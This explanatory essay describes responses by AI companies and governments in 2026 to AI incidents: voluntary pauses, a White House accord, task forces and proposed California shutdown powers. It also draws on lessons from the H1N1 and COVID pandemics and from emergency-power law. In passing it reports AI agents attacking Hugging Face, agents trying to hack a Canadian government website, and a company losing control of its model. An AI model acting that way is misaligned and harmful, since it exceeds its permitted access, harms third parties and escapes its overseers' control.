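Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of Claude after rapid self-improvement begins, in which case Anthropic's rule would add 84 days in total, compared with 12 to 18 months under the law Amodei proposes. Even those figures may be too high, since a company could use the waiting time for work it would have to do anyway.

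Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the announcement a step in the right direction, but believes that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an agreement such as Plan A. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anyone who shares Lifland's view of the danger will consider all these pauses far too short, no matter how promptly the companies began them.

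Competition limits what any company will do alone. In an essay published the same day as Amodei's, OpenAI said that its September pause had hurt its competitive position and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. It proposed shared thresholds that a company could pass only after showing that its safeguards were sufficient, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). OpenAI would base them mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and the first would depend on whether people could still monitor the models. For now, a company that pauses puts itself at a disadvantage and also decides when to resume, which helps to explain why these pauses were short.

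### What governments did

Governments took longer to respond, and by early December most of what they had produced was plans.

| Response | Begun | Done by early December | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | 29 September | Six companies signed, and officials set dates with them on 3 December | First deadlines on 31 December |
| US–China incident channel | 25 September | Both governments agreed to set it up | Regular use |
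| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October | An official began designing a reporting system, and agencies published voluntary practices | Report to the President in about February |
| Justice Department task force | 5 November | Two officials took charge | Investigations |
| California | September | Two new laws, and expert proposals for more | Legislation on the proposals |

The White House AI accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. On 3 December officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to agree on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of its models, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee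 review their compliance by the end of January.

The first deadline comes 164 days after OpenAI traced the July attack to its agents. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it will grow by a factor of about 2.5 in that time. Outside audits could be a real improvement if the auditors can look wherever they like and publish what they find, but they will add little if the companies choose both the auditor and the questions.

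On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). Its recommendations are due within 120 days, around the beginning of February. Its subjects include risks to banking, energy, transport and water, and the possible harm from too much regulation (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Democrats in Congress object that a task force can't replace enforceable safeguards.

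The task force did start quickly. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October, it said that developers must report such incidents immediately. At its first formal meeting a few days later, it asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a reporting process. The next day, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes Clayton as saying that companies answer for what their products do, even when an AI system acts on its own. The task force is considering whether to make reporting compulsory.

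A separate Justice Department task force will investigate foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse American AI (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). None of the incidents in the first table involved an outside attacker of that kind.

The United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, and Amodei praised it in his essay. The two governments planned a further exchange by November. The channel's value will depend on whether either government would tell its main rival about an embarrassing accident, and the announcement alone isn't evidence that either would.

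California has gone further than Washington. Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and another that creates a register of AI auditors. On 18 November he published expert recommendations that would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). These are still proposals, so the state couldn't yet use such powers in another incident.

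The US midterm elections made federal AI legislation more likely, but it would still be hard to pass. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives in the new Congress. Even if every Democrat supported an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a presidential veto. Modest measures such as compulsory incident reporting might win that many votes, but a law that substantially slowed AI development probably wouldn't.

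### Rehearsing a crisis

Some institutions have tried to find out in advance how they would respond to a crisis. For RAND's *Infinite Potential*, researchers ran seven two-hour games in the "Day After AGI" series between June 2025 and April 2026. Former federal officials, academics, law students and RAND staff played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the President on security.

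All seven games used the same scenario, in which China begins an online influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger about losing jobs to AI and their fears about its safety. The campaign then escalates into physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Notetakers recorded the discussions on a standard form, and the researchers looked for recurring themes.

The players struggled to decide who was responsible for the campaign in time to respond. Protest, foreign propaganda, hacking and sabotage were hard to tell apart, and the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses seemed too weak or too slow. State and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies. The players also thought the propaganda succeeded mainly because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, rather than because it was convincing. RAND recommends written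 playbooks for such crises, faster information sharing between agencies, and partnerships with AI developers set up in advance.

Real events give some support to the finding about responsibility. OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's disclosure to identify its own agents, even though it held the records. When AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, the research group Transluce found tactics that resembled those of OpenAI's agents but wouldn't confidently attribute the attempts to the company.

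Games like these are good at exposing gaps, such as a decision that nobody has the authority to make. They can't show how likely the scenario is, because the designers chose it. They also leave out much of what slows a real government, including lawyers, tired staff and rivalry between departments. A two-hour limit may force decisions that real officials would postpone, and players who know nothing is at stake may take risks they would avoid in office.

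Seven games are also too few to estimate how often something would go wrong. If all seven ended with a late response and were a random sample, the true rate of timely responses could still be as high as 35%, since at that rate seven late responses in a row would happen about 5% of the time (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). And the games covered only one kind of crisis, so they are little help in predicting how officials would handle a company that had lost control of its own model, which is closer to what happened in July.

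AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have also held exercises on scenarios in which an AI system disrupts banks, telecommunications, power or water, according to Axios reporting summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. OpenAI confirmed that it runs such exercises and said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. The planning also covers how to brief Congress after a disaster, when legislators might try to slow or stop AI development.

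It makes sense for a company to prepare for that conversation, but its interests would differ from the public's. It would know far more than Congress about what had gone wrong and would have a strong reason to argue against a shutdown. Joint exercises with government officials would reduce that imbalance. Publishing the weaknesses the exercises exposed, with the dangerous details removed, would let outsiders see whether anyone had fixed them.

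### Too much in 2009, too little in 2020

Public health has a longer record of warnings, which includes both kinds of mistake. In April 2009 a new strain of H1N1 influenza appeared in Mexico and the United States. Using its existing six-phase pandemic alert system, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared phase 4 on 27 April, phase 5 two days later and phase 6, a full pandemic, on 11 June.

WHO's pandemic phases measured how far a virus had spread and took no account of how dangerous it was. This was expensive because some European governments had signed "sleeping" contracts with vaccine makers, which took effect when WHO declared phase 6. The contracts were the kind of automatic trigger that advocates of if-then commitments want. They worked as designed, and countries bought far more vaccine than they used. France ordered 94 million doses, vaccinated fewer than six million people and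 began cancelling about half of the order in January 2010.

Later that year the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights body, accused WHO and national governments of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. A WHO review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg was more sympathetic in its 2011 report. It found no evidence that drug companies had improperly influenced the decisions, but criticised the complexity of the phases and the lack of a consistent way to describe severity.

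The criticism of overreaction also needs to be qualified. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but a 2012 study led by Fatimah Dawood estimated that the virus killed roughly 284,000 people in its first year (range 152,000 to 575,000). That is similar to the toll of an ordinary flu season, though the victims were much younger. The response was too large in some countries, but it came too late in others, including the United States, where most of the vaccine arrived after infections had peaked in late October.

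How much the mistake cost depended on the terms of the contracts. Britain had two suppliers. The government could end its agreement with Baxter, which included a break clause. The agreement with GlaxoSmithKline had no such clause, so Britain had to negotiate a smaller order and still take about 35 million doses. Some effects were permanent. Researchers later linked GlaxoSmithKline's vaccine, Pandemrix, to narcolepsy, an incurable sleep disorder, in a small number of people, many of them children and teenagers.

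Governments made the opposite mistake with COVID-19. Chinese authorities reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and scientists published the virus's genome less than two weeks later. WHO declared an international emergency, its highest formal alarm, on 30 January 2020, but many governments did little until March. Britain ordered people to stay at home on 23 March, 53 days after the declaration.

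An independent panel set up by WHO called February 2020 a lost month, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry used the same phrase in its November 2025 report. The Inquiry cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave, 48% of the total. Critics dispute that number because people had already begun to stay at home voluntarily. The claim that an earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths is easier to defend, because infections were doubling roughly every three to four days, so a week's delay meant about four times as many.

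In the United States, a lack of working COVID-19 tests was a bigger obstacle than a lack of money. Officials had been drawing on an emergency fund since January 2020, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out faulty test kits in early February, and regulators didn't let most other laboratories use their own tests until 29 February. For more than three weeks, the country had few ways to find out how far the virus had spread.

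If AI planners base a trigger on the time horizon, they could repeat WHO's mistake in the influenza case, which was to ignore severity. The COVID case shows the danger of waiting for certainty while something is growing exponentially. AI capabilities double far more slowly than the virus did, so a week's delay matters much less. But Britain's week of delay allowed two doublings, which would take eight months at a four-month doubling time, and governments often spend that long on a single budget request.

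Britain lost money on surplus influenza vaccine, and a better contract would have saved more of that money. That loss was far smaller than the deaths of spring 2020, which nothing could reverse. The difference supports preparing early, provided that contracts have break clauses and officials check the products carefully.

### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

Governments can unwind funding and contracts fairly easily. Giving up powers to close businesses or shut down computers is harder, and the pandemic provided several tests of whether governments do it.

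Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, declared an emergency on 10 March 2020. The state legislature extended it until 30 April and then refused to extend it again, but she continued under a 1945 law that set no time limit. On 2 October the Michigan Supreme Court struck that law down because it gave the governor too much of the legislature's power. By then she had governed by emergency order for 155 days without the legislature's approval. Within days of the ruling, the state health department reissued many of the restrictions under a different law.

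In May 2021, Pennsylvania's voters amended the state constitution so that a governor's disaster declaration expires after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Before that, a governor could repeatedly renew a 90-day declaration without the legislature's approval. Governor Tom Wolf had done this with a declaration on opioid overdoses since January 2018. The legislature declined to extend it in August 2021 and it lapsed, although overdoses were still killing thousands of Pennsylvanians a year. People who worry about permanent emergencies and people who worry about fragile safeguards can both cite this case, the first for the three and a half years of renewals and the second for the lapse.

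The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants states to settle such questions before an AI emergency. It notes that many state laws define a disaster broadly enough to cover almost any "man-made" event, and then let the governor suspend regulations, restrict movement or seize property. It would add four limits:

- **Trigger.** A governor needs objective, verifiable findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a company's own unexamined warning isn't enough.
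- **Approval.** The declaration lapses unless the legislature ratifies it within a short period, such as 14 days.
- **Duration.** It expires after a fixed time, and each renewal takes a new vote and new evidence.
- **Scope.** The law lists which powers apply to AI incidents and excludes the most sweeping ones.

The limits on scope are the most clearly worthwhile, because a governor can disconnect a dangerous model without the power to take over unrelated businesses. The requirement for independent findings could cause more trouble. METR published its independent account of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI had identified its agents. If a governor had needed a comparable report, OpenAI would have announced its pause before the governor could act. Cato replies that its reforms leave governors free to act in the first hours of a real crisis, but they do so only if the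 law accepts a provisional finding at that stage. For example, a state testing body could confirm within 48 hours that an incident was real and continuing, and finish its full investigation later.

Fourteen days may also be too short in some states. The Texas legislature normally meets for 140 days every two years, so it would often have to return for a special session to ratify a declaration. Requiring a special session is reasonable when the state is seizing a data centre, but burdensome when it is ordering companies to preserve their records.

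A shutdown order under California's proposed power would be easy to reverse, because a company can usually restart a model soon after the order ends, but hospitals or banks that relied on the model could suffer during the shutdown. Legislators would still have to decide what counts as an emergency, who confirms it and when an order expires.

### Expiry by default or renewal by default

Some temporary powers last for decades. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors kept renewing it for more than 45 years. Expiry dates don't always prevent this, because legislators may extend a law with little debate. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave investigators wider access to business records and set that power to expire at the end of 2005. Congress renewed the power several times before it lapsed in March 2020.

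Useful protections can also lapse without anyone deciding to end them. A 2015 American law protected companies from lawsuits when they shared information about cyberattacks with each other and the government. It had broad support, but it expired on 30 September 2025 while Congress was arguing about the budget, and companies went without that protection for six weeks.

A small yearly chance that a measure will end becomes a large one over ten years. Suppose a law requires AI companies to report incidents and must be renewed every year. If legislators renew it 95% of the time, it has a 60% chance of surviving ten years (0.95¹⁰). Now suppose a governor can renew an emergency power alone, and the legislature has a 10% chance each year of ending it. That power has a 35% chance of still being in force after ten years (0.9¹⁰). These probabilities are invented, but they show how much depends on what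 happens when the legislature doesn't act.

Some measures should therefore expire by default, while others should continue. An order that shuts down a model or limits what companies may research should expire unless legislators renew it, because it burdens companies heavily and gives officials a power they could abuse. A duty to report incidents requires little work and, like a testing centre, shouldn't lapse just because a few years have been quiet. It should continue until legislators repeal it, with regular reviews to remove questions that no longer matter.

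Pauses by companies need a different rule, because in 2026 each company decided for itself when to end its pause. OpenAI could have announced its restart on 1 October instead of three weeks later, and it could have asked METR and Redwood to check the repairs first. A law could require both without fixing the length of any pause. The check would have to be quick, because months of inspection after every voluntary pause would give companies a strong reason not to pause.
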